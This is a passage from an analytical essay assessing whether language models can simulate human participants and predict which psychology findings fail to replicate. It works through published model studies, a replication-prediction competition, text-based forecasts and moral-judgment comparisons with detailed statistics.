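| Model and temperature | Replicated findings reproduced | Failed findings reproduced | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of calling everything replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 1.0 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
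| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Llama, 1.0 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, 1.0 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Llama, 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The counts come from the paper's appendix, which lists an effect size and p-value for each item. Counting an effect as reproduced when it is positive and significant matches every precision and recall value in the paper's summary. The number of studies sometimes differs, though. For GPT-4o at 1.0, the appendix has 11 studies and the summary has 10. The summary has one fewer study only in the settings that include the life satisfaction item, and in all of them, so its count probably omits that item. Since no model reproduced that finding, the precision and recall are the same either way.

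### A rule that beats the models

Across all 14 studies, calling everything replicable gives nine true positives, five false positives and no misses:

F1 = 18 / (18 + 5) ≈ 0.78

The best score in the abstract is Mistral's 0.77. When the rule is applied only to the studies each model answered, it scores higher than the model in 13 of the 15 settings. The two exceptions are Qwen and Mistral at 1.5, which scored 0.80 against the rule's 0.75, but only five studies had usable answers at that setting.

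The problem is partly due to F1, which ignores failed findings that the model correctly rejects. F1 therefore suits a search for replicable findings better than a search for weak ones, which Saynova and colleagues say is their main interest. They cite precision as evidence that the models can identify weak findings, but a model that shows hardly any effects has few chances to show a false one. Llama at 0.1 reproduced only the finding about "consumers", and its precision was perfect because that finding had replicated. Picking one of its 13 studies at random would also have given perfect precision 62% of the time.

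Llama's four out of four at 1.0 is more impressive, but not by much. Of the 12 studies it answered, eight had replicated in people. If it had picked four of them at random, the probability that all four had replicated would be

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.14

For Mistral at 1.0, picking six of 11 studies at random would do at least as well about 20% of the time.

When a small open model doesn't reproduce an effect, the chance that the finding is weak rises from 36% to 47%. Across all temperatures, the three open models gave 137 results, and 50 of them (36%) were on failed findings. The models didn't reproduce the effect in 99 of the 137, and 47 of those 99 (47%) were on failed findings. For GPT-4o, the chance rises only from 38% to 40%, which is too little to help a researcher looking for weak findings.

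The small models are more informative when they show an effect. Of the 38 effects they reproduced, 35 had replicated in people. These are not 38 independent results, since the same item can count up to 12 times and Knobe's side-effect finding accounts for nine of the 35, so it is safer to count items. At least one small model reproduced each of the nine replicated findings at some temperature, while three of the five failed findings never appeared in any of them. If the three missing items were picked at random from the 14, the probability that all three would be failed findings is about 3%.

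This is the study's best evidence that small models can tell the two groups apart, but it is weak. Nobody planned the comparison in advance, so the 3% makes the result look stronger than it is. The result also depends on the signs of two effects that are hard to check.

### Which failed findings appeared

The table shows how many temperatures gave a positive, significant effect, out of those with usable answers.

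| Failed finding | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue a goal (Kay and colleagues) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| People prefer a kiss to $50 more often at a 1% chance (Rottenstreich and Hsee) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| A director's encouragement of kissing seems more intentional when the couples are gay (Inbar and colleagues) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
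| Asking about a relationship first ties that answer more closely to life satisfaction (Schwarz and colleagues) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| People both award and deny custody more often to a parent with extreme traits (Shafir) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In total, GPT-4o reproduced findings that had failed to replicate in 5 of 13 cases (38%) and findings that had replicated in 9 of 21 (43%). Excluding cases in which its answers varied too little to calculate an effect, it reproduced half of each group (5 of 10 and 9 of 18). The three small models together reproduced failed findings in 3 of 50 cases (6%) and replicated findings in 35 of 87 (40%).

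The kiss effect is the clearest case of a model reproducing a published finding that failed to replicate in people. The effect size was 0.74 in the original study and −0.08 in Many Labs 2. GPT-4o's effect size was 0.16 at the lowest temperature, and 0.40 and 0.37 at the two higher ones, about half of the original effect.

Recall is a natural explanation, since a larger model can retain more of its training data and none of the small models showed the effect. But it also seems plausible that people would prefer the romantic prize when the chance of winning is low, so GPT-4o could have picked up the idea from ordinary writing. For GPT-3.5, reversing the order of the options turned no difference into a large effect in the opposite direction. Saynova and colleagues report no such check for GPT-4o, so its result could also be due to the order of the options.

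The small models' agreement with people on this item means little, because the models' choices hardly depended on the odds of winning. Qwen gave the same answer in every run at three of its four temperatures. Llama and Mistral either gave the same answer in every run or had effects of 0.01 or less.

GPT-4o's result on goals is much weaker. It was significant only at a temperature of 1.0 (p = .033), and the effect size was d = 0.10, compared with 0.49 in the original study. A few results like this will occur by chance across 171 tests. With a threshold of .01, the result would no longer be significant, and GPT-4o's precision at that temperature would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

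GPT-4o often refused to answer the item about gay kissing or gave other unusable answers, which ruled the study out at the two lower temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, enough answers were valid, and the model rated the director's encouragement as more intentional when the couples were gay (d = 0.46). Neither GPT-3.5 nor the people in Many Labs 2 showed this difference. The result differs somewhat from the published finding because Saynova and colleagues compared the average ratings for the two versions and left out disgust.

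On the custody item, the small models' results agreed with the replication. The effect was slightly reversed in Many Labs 2 (−0.13), and Llama's was reversed at every temperature, by between −0.42 and −1.04. This counts as a success for a screening tool, but as estimates of the effect in people, Llama's figures were three to eight times too large. GPT-4o's effect size at temperature 1.0 was −15.73 with p = .79. A difference that large should be highly significant, so the calculation probably broke down because the answers barely varied.

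### Signs that are hard to check

The interpretation of the life satisfaction item depends on the sign of the effect. Saynova and colleagues could calculate the effect nine times, across all four models, and it was significant and negative each time. A negative effect means that asking about the relationship first weakened its link with life satisfaction, which counts as a correct rejection of the original finding. If someone had entered the two question orders the wrong way round, the same numbers would mean that every model reproduced a failed finding.

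There is no direct evidence of such a sign error, but readers can't rule it out because the paper gives only the differences, not the correlations behind them. Park and colleagues previously made this mistake with the same item, printing the GPT-3.5 result with the wrong sign. If the signs were reversed, the models would have reproduced failed findings in 17 of 63 cases instead of 8. The small models would have missed only two failed findings throughout, and the 3% probability would rise to 11%.

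GPT-4o's result on the train dilemma also looks odd. At 0.1 the effect was −1.84, which would mean it found pushing a man in front of the train more acceptable than diverting it. Almost no one thinks this. GPT-3.5 gave the opposite answer, and Qwen's effect was strongly positive. The appendix plots the open models' answers but not GPT-4o's, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4o really answered this way. An error here would have lowered its recall, so corrections could raise the models' scores as well as lower them.

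### When temperature decides the result

Low temperatures inflated many of the effect sizes. GPT-4o's effect on the "consumers" item was 6.53 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.59 at 0.5, compared with 0.12 in people. But the model's effect on Knobe's item was above 10 at every temperature.

Effect sizes often couldn't be calculated at the lowest temperature, 0.1. The appendix gives none for 35 of the 171 results, 29 of them at that temperature. Saynova and colleagues counted such cases as failed replications, reasoning that the model had still produced a sample. Under this rule, Mistral at 0.1 got credit for correctly rejecting four of the five failed findings because its answers didn't vary enough for a test. The rule lowers recall but doesn't inflate precision, which depends only on the effects a model shows. Leaving those cases out would raise Mistral's recall at 0.1 from 0.22 to 0.50.

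High temperatures cause a different problem. At 1.5, Qwen and Mistral often produced random text, and only five studies each survived.

Saynova and colleagues expected temperature to change only the spread of the answers, and the plots they examined seemed to confirm it. Yet in three cases the effect was significant in both directions, depending on the temperature:

| Model | Finding | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
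|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A teacher seems more likely to call on a student who hasn't prepared | none | 0.18 | −0.17 | not run |
| Llama | The same | −4.42 | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | An expensive scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat | none | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

A change in spread alone can't do this, so the means must have moved too. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 a model rates the unprepared student's chance of being called on as 3 in 60% of runs and as 6 in the other 40%, for a mean of 4.2. For the prepared student it always answers 4, so the difference is 0.2 in the expected direction. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives the more likely answer for the unprepared student, 3, in about 98% of runs. The mean falls to 3.05, and the difference becomes −0.95.

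Low temperature replaces the average answer with the most common one, and these two answers can rank the conditions differently. A researcher who tried only one temperature could therefore correctly report either that GPT-4o reproduces the finding about the unprepared student or that it reverses it, depending on the temperature. Researchers haven't agreed on a temperature at which a model's answers represent people, although 1.0 at least leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

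Saynova and colleagues call their work a first step and ask for a larger set of studies, which seems right. They conclude that models show potential for flagging weak findings. The small models' results give some support for this, but GPT-4o's give none. With five failed findings, one mistaken sign could change the result.

### Free choice and cognitive dissonance

GPT-4o has also been tested on another effect that failed to replicate, though apparently not because it had failed. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to fit. In the standard experiment, people write an essay arguing for something they oppose. Their attitude is supposed to shift towards the essay's position if they believe they chose to write it, but shift less or not at all if they were ordered to, because the order gives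 them an excuse.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories. Most of the students wrote either in favour of raising tuition fees or, as a control, about a neutral topic. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that those who argued for higher fees became more favourable to them than the control group did. But those who had a choice changed no more than those who had none.

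In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rate him as a leader. They told the model to ignore the essay and give its true view. In the choice condition, they told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. In the other condition, they demanded a particular essay. The study included 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups.

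The ratings, in standard deviations from the overall average, were:

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Without a choice, the favourable essay raised the rating by about 0.95 compared with the unrelated one, and the hostile essay lowered it by 0.81. With a choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09. Choice made each shift about a third larger, and both increases were significant.

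So GPT-4o showed the effect of choice that thousands of people had not. Lehr and colleagues treat that effect as an established feature of human psychology and conclude that the model has something that functions like a sense of self. They also describe the model's large shift without a choice as untypical of people, although the multilab study found that people shifted in the same way. Both of their claims about people come from the older literature, which GPT-4o matched only on the effect of choice.

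A model trained on decades of writing about dissonance could easily have learned that choosing freely to write an essay changes the writer's mind. The prompts may also be responsible, because they differed in more than whether the model had a choice. One gave a polite explanation of what the researchers needed, and the other gave an order. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a published critique, argues that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers, and that none of this requires the model to have a self.

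Lehr and colleagues checked whether the model had written more persuasive essays about Putin when it had a choice, which could explain the effect. They had Claude 3.5 rate the quality and tone of the 600 essays, and adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), they reject the critique, present new data against it, and deny having claimed that the model is conscious or feels dissonance. The argument about selfhood matters less to the question of failed findings than whether the effect would persist with different wording that keeps the choice, or with a topic that has no link to the dissonance literature.

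It's also a less clean test than the kiss item. GPT-4o answered as itself, not as a simulated participant, and the human replication used a different topic and an updated version of the original procedure. The human result is also disputed. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a commentary that reanalyses the replication data, suggests that the laboratory setting or changes over time may explain why choice made no difference. If that is right, GPT-4o may be showing a real human tendency that the replication missed.

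### Famous failures and newer models

No published study appears to have tested simulated participants for money priming, the claim that reminders of money make people more self-centred, or ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use, though both are among the best-known findings that failed to replicate. It is less clear whether anyone has tested moral cleansing or the claim that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. A prompt could easily describe the form, but a simulated participant has nothing to gain by lying on it.

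Models have answered direct questions about some of these findings, though not as simulated participants. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a way to make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity as they write. When asked what law of psychology the ego depletion experiments establish, the unadjusted model answered that people have limited willpower. It also accepted the claim that expansive "power poses" make people more successful. After the adjustment, it said that neither set of experiments established anything. The questions were worded as if the experiments had proved something, which encourages the wrong answer, and the model is now very old.

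Saynova and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated their test on current ones. Studies of newer models have looked at other effects. For example, *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione) tested GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models for money illusion, which is unrelated to money priming. It is the habit of judging money by its face value instead of what it can buy.

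A small check on Claude Opus 4.7 in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gives little evidence that newer models remember more of the literature. Given 180 papers, the model reported recalling 14, and when it gave an effect size for the main claim, the figure was never within 0.20 of the correct value. But a model can learn the direction of an effect without learning its size, and the kiss study is probably better known than most of those papers.

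Some of the materials for a better test may already exist. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) score models only on the 45 hypotheses in HumanStudy-Bench that later human studies support. They also rebuilt some hypotheses without such support. Lacking support is not the same as failing to replicate, so someone would first have to test each of these on people. Running them on current models would then cost very little.

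## Predicting which findings will fail to replicate

The strongest evidence that models predict how people respond, rather than repeat published results, comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published in *Nature* in July 2026. They compared GPT-4's simulated answers with the results of 70 survey experiments, many of which came out after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts. Other teams have tried to predict replication from the paper or the claim itself, without simulating participants, and have had less success.

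### Seventy survey experiments

The experiments were preregistered and used nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. For each experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 the design, the answer scales and profiles of invented participants. The profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions to get a predicted effect. This method is closer to simulation than to asking a model directly for the outcome, though the researchers call the results predictions.

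*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predictions and 476 real effects, which means that the predictions account for about 72% of the variation. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. The *Nature* version uses a slightly different archive and also reports high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff. Several open-weight models did well too.

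The models can't have predicted the results of the unseen studies by recalling them. They could have relied on intuitions they share with people, since human forecasters also guessed the effects well. That isn't a problem if the aim is to predict how people behave, but it leaves open how the models would do when those intuitions are wrong.

Cui and colleagues found rank correlations of only about 0.5 between human and model effects. The correlations may be low partly because the human results came from ordinary published studies, which often misstate effect sizes.

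Even in the better archive, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz points out. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If the real effects of three messages are 0, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 7 and 11, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model more than doubled two effects and predicted a third that doesn't exist. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that models often show effects where people show none.

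The correlations were lower on a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many treatments at once. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model. The correlations may have dropped because the treatments in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome, so the model has to rank similar messages against each other. Across 70 unrelated experiments, it can also benefit from knowing which topics people are easily persuaded about.

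Even so, these results are far better than GPT-3.5's performance would have suggested. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the actual effect sizes was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts. This was only one experiment, but the wide gap between the two models is a good reason not to assume that Park and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 apply to later models.

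Findings on moral topics may be harder for language models to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, but say the predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Like Cui and colleagues, they score the model against published results, whether or not those results would replicate.

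### An archive with few false effects

The qualities that make the *Nature* archive a good record of how people respond also make it a poor place to look for false findings. Its 70 experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each. With two groups of 850, an observed effect of d = 0.10 is statistically significant, so a small but real effect can reach significance without being overestimated by chance. The preregistered plans limited researchers' freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. The archive also includes unpublished studies, so inclusion did not depend on a journal accepting the results.

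As a result, the archive contains few cases in which people behave differently from what the literature reports. The results GPT-4 might have learned were probably right, and studies from after the cutoff had no reported results for it to learn. Neither kind of study can show what a model does with something like the kiss effect, where the training data may include a famous result that new participants do not show.

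Ashokkumar and colleagues did use their archives to assess whether the model could identify effects that need replication. A researcher might do this by flagging any result that differs sharply from the model's prediction. The value of such a flag depends heavily on how many findings are false to begin with. Suppose the model flags 80% of false effects and 20% of true ones. In a literature where half of the effects are false, 80% of the flagged effects really are false. In an archive where 5% are false, the figure is only

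0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

and most flags point to the model's own mistakes.

Researchers could create unreliable results by analysing small subsets of a large experiment, then test whether a model can spot these flukes. But the model would have had no chance to learn them, because nobody published them, taught them to students or wrote about them online.

### The replication competition

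Asking a program how likely a published claim is to replicate is a more direct way to find weak studies than simulating participants. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that runs large replication projects, launched a public competition in 2025 to test this approach.

In the first round, described in Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), ten teams received 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. For each claim they got the details of the article, the result someone had tried to replicate and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use language models or any other automated method to predict the replication outcomes. These were not yet public, so no program could have looked them up or been trained on them.

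Each team gave every claim a score from 0 to 1, its estimated probability of replicating. The organisers graded these with the *Brier score*:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the predicted probability that claim i replicates, and oᵢ is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who knows nothing can answer 0.5 every time and score exactly 0.25, because each squared error is 0.25 whether or not the claim replicates.

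No team beat 0.25 in the first round. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the organisers then released the outcomes as training data for the second round, in which all 15 teams beat 0.25. In the third round, 8 of 15 did. The table uses each team's best set of predictions. Its last column compares the fifth of claims that the teams rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest.

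| Round | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated minus lowest-rated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

The second round looks less like a breakthrough by other measures than it does in the last column. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first and 63% in the second. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been 52% and 55% accurate. The AUC is the probability that a claim that replicated gets a higher score than one that failed, and 0.50 is chance. Its median rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The second-round programs were typically better than chance at ranking claims, but many of the claims that failed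 still got scores around 0.5 or higher.

The third round is harder to interpret. The Center for Open Science breaks the Brier score into three parts: how uncertain the outcomes are overall, how well the scores separate successes from failures, and how closely they match the actual replication rates. The first part hardly changed between rounds. Separation got slightly worse, and the scores ran too high, especially the most confident ones. The organisers suggest that teams had become used to a replication rate about ten points above the one they met. This alone could sink a weak program. A team that answered 0.55 for every claim, the rate from the previous round, would have scored

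0.46 × 0.45² + 0.54 × 0.55² ≈ 0.257

and lost to the constant 0.5.

The source of the claims also changed. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, and the third used claims from a project on health behaviour. A method tuned to one collection may not work on the next, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant for new papers. But a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight, so a few surprising outcomes could have changed these figures considerably.

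The organisers will consider automated prediction a workable way to assess research only once programs consistently score below 0.20. Teams can choose their own methods, so the scores don't isolate what language models contribute.

### Programs that never predicted failure

Three earlier AI systems also failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built the systems using different techniques and trained them to predict how human experts would rate a claim's replicability. The systems matched the spread of the experts' ratings modestly well. Expert ratings are a questionable target, though, because a system that predicted them perfectly would copy the experts' mistakes.

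A related experiment shows how a respectable score can conceal this failure. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, created *prediction markets* in which simulated traders bet on replications. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance of replication. The simulated traders were simple betting rules rather than language models. They were trained on 402 earlier replications and given 41 facts about each paper.

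The artificial market gave prices between 61 and 76 cents for all 30 test studies, predicting that every one would replicate. Seventeen did, and the market missed all 13 failures.

Human researchers traded on 15 of the same studies without artificial traders. Seven of these failed to replicate. The humans priced four of the seven below 50 cents, but also three that did replicate. In psychology, their prices missed the outcome by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.53 for the artificial market. A constant price of 50 cents would have missed by 0.50. With only five psychology studies, the size of the human advantage is very uncertain. The markets ran in 2023, and newer systems may do better.

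### What experts know and what the p-value knows

Larger collections of human forecasts give a better idea of the accuracy a program has to beat. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers used surveys and prediction markets to forecast whether 103 published findings would replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that, across the four projects, the markets were right in 73% of cases and the surveys in 66%.

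Experts therefore know something about which findings will replicate, but it is less clear that they know much beyond what the statistics show. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) compared prediction markets with a forecast based on the original study's p-value. To make this forecast, Vu and Faridani estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then calculate how often a finding with a given p-value should replicate.

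If a study's estimate were exactly right and its p-value were .05, a second study of the same size would have a 50% chance of reaching significance. But estimates that only just reach significance are usually too high, so the real chance is lower. Vu and Faridani estimate that in psychology it is 22% at p = .05, 37% at p = .01, and 80% at about p = .00005.

On 70 findings with both kinds of forecast, the p-value method, which ignores what a study is about, did about as well as markets of specialists who could read the paper. The method's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220 (lower is better). In psychology alone, both scored 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. The markets did worse than the p-value method on economics experiments and better on a set of social science studies from *Science* and *Nature*.

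The markets did not clearly beat simpler methods in two other comparisons. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the market's opening price, which was based on the p-value, classified 76% of the claims correctly, while the final price, after experts had traded, classified 69% correctly. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* calculates that the markets for a well-known psychology replication project did not do significantly better than betting on failure every time. That rule works only when most replications fail, as they did in that project, but it is still a low standard for a market to meet.

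To meet the target of 0.20, programs would have to do better than expert markets did, although on different claims. The organisers gave the teams p-values whenever they had them, so some or all of the teams' advantage over 0.25 could have come from the p-values. Comparing the programs with a forecast based on p-values alone would show how much they gained from the content of the claims.

### Clues in the wording

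The text of a paper seems to carry some extra information. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, collected 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics that other researchers had tried to replicate, 42% of them successfully. They trained one statistical model on facts about each study, including its sample size, p-value, effect size, topic and authors, and others on the words used to describe the study in the original paper.

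The researchers represented each word as a list of 100 numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and averaged the lists over the whole description. Averaging discards word order, so the predictions could not depend on the logic of an argument or on whether a design made sense. A model using these averages still predicted replication about as well as one using the facts, with an AUC of 0.703 against 0.696. A model using the facts and all the measures of wording reached 0.725.

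That gain is small. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random splits of the studies into training and test sets, adding the text helped in 70% of them. They also ran a more demanding test, training the model on articles from before 2012 and applying it to later ones. Adding the text raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82 in this test, although the test set had only 63 studies.

The researchers then counted particular kinds of words and found that descriptions of studies that replicated had more quantifiers, such as "each" and "more", and more words expressing certainty. Descriptions of studies that failed were more abstract and had more positive words, such as "strong" and "important". They also tended to read like stories, building up tension and then resolving it. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers have a sense of how solid their results are, and may try harder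 to persuade readers when the results are shaky.

This is plausible but hard to confirm. Herzenstein and colleagues tested around 60 features of the text, so about three would reach p < .05 by chance, and a difference in any single type of word is weak evidence. Some of the patterns may also reflect the subject of a study. Failed studies used more words to do with touch and feeling, including "hand" and "weight", but experiments on bodily cues would be expected to use such words, and many of those experiments failed to replicate. The researchers adjusted for topic using keywords, which are a coarse measure. Their most direct check compared studies that had replicated with studies from the same article that had not. Many features of the wording differed, but only six articles contained both kinds of study.

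Experts may pick up on the same signals. The statistical model's predictions correlated at 0.51 with prediction-market prices when it used only the facts about a study, and at 0.61 when it also used the text. A language model reading a paper could presumably learn these cues too. The cues may become less reliable, because nearly all of these articles were written before researchers could use chatbots to polish their prose, and a chatbot can make a weak study sound as precise and confident as a strong one.

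### Why reading a paper differs from simulating its participants

The prompt for a simulated participant in the kiss study describes a kiss, $50 and the odds of winning. The original study's sample size of 40, its p-value of .027 and the paper's wording would make a careful reader suspicious, but the prompt includes none of them. By Vu and Faridani's estimates for psychology, a replication of the same size would have had a 22% to 37% chance of success.

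Suppose two teams test the same hypothesis with the same materials, one on 40 people and the other on 4,000, and both report a significant effect. A program that reads the papers should rate the second finding as more likely to replicate. Simulated participants would give the same answers for both studies, because the prompts are identical.

Simulation could help when a study's statistics don't show whether its effect is real. Suppose two studies of different hypotheses each have 40 participants and a p-value of .027, but only one of the effects is real. Simulated participants could distinguish them, provided that they respond to the materials as people do. If they instead reproduce the responses reported in the literature, they will show both effects, and the false finding will seem to have passed a second test.

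The two methods also go wrong in different ways. A program that marks down papers for small samples and excited prose will reject some true findings from poor papers. It can estimate only how much a particular study should persuade us, not what people would do. A simulation always produces an estimate of the effect, however little evidence the original study offered.

Memorization also affects prediction and simulation differently. A model that has memorized the result of Many Labs 2 can correctly predict that the kiss effect will fail to replicate, even if it is not good at judging papers. A simulation that draws on the original study will show the false effect.

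Combining the methods should help because they rely on different information, but only if simulated participants show real effects more often than false ones. In Saynova and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o reproduced the original finding in 43% of cases where it had replicated and 38% of cases where it had not. At these rates, if a paper's statistics give its finding a 30% chance of replicating, learning that GPT-4o also shows the effect would raise that chance by less than three percentage points.

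## Models as stand-ins for human moral judgment

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with people's. The scenarios came from five published papers and included being rude to a waiter, taking another driver's parking space and pulling a stranger out of the path of a car. People had rated each act on a scale from very immoral to very moral, and the model rated the same acts after seeing examples from a separate set of 16. Across 464 scenarios, the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95. In the one dataset that allowed comparison by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men, for women and for different age groups.

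Dillion and colleagues were more cautious than their title suggests. They called the result an anecdote and said that human participants were safe from replacement for now. They also suggested that moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict because most of these scenarios depend on plain features such as an intention, a harm and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when two values conflicted. For example, people condemned a coach who cheered for the opposing team, but the model did not.

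### What the correlation measures

A correlation of 0.95 means that when people rate one act as worse than another, the model nearly always does too. Each scenario had only one version, so the data contain no conditions to compare and can't be used to measure treatment effects.

A model could even show a false effect in every scenario and keep the same correlation. Suppose that adding "you have just washed your hands" to the prompt raises the model's rating of every act by half a point, while washing has no effect on people. If h stands for people's average ratings and m for the model's, then

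corr(h, m + 0.5) = corr(h, m)

because adding the same amount to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. The model would still score 0.95. Anyone who wants to use models in experiments needs evidence about how their answers change between conditions, and the 464 ratings offer none.

### Rewording the scenarios

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues collected some evidence of this kind in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They chose 30 of the scenarios and reworded each to change its meaning while keeping most of the words, in one case altering a single letter. They then recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated both sets ten times.

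The table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios, with the original version first.

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
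| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner / its key | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. The models changed theirs much less:

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | CENTAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original acts | – | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded acts | – | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
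| Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average change in rating | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

The correlations of 0.99 on the original acts show only that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. The published averages for these 30 acts fall into two tight clusters, with the 16 good acts averaging about 3.0 and the 14 bad ones about −2.7. A rater who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would also correlate with people at 0.99. The full set of 464 acts probably contained more mild cases, so the original correlation of 0.95 may show somewhat more.

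Some of the rewordings are odd, such as one in which a person closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about the new versions, with the typical standard deviation rising from about 1.6 to 2.2, and a model might mistake a strange word for a typing error. But the instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not mistakes, and other rewordings, such as one about a rightfully convicted prisoner, are not odd.

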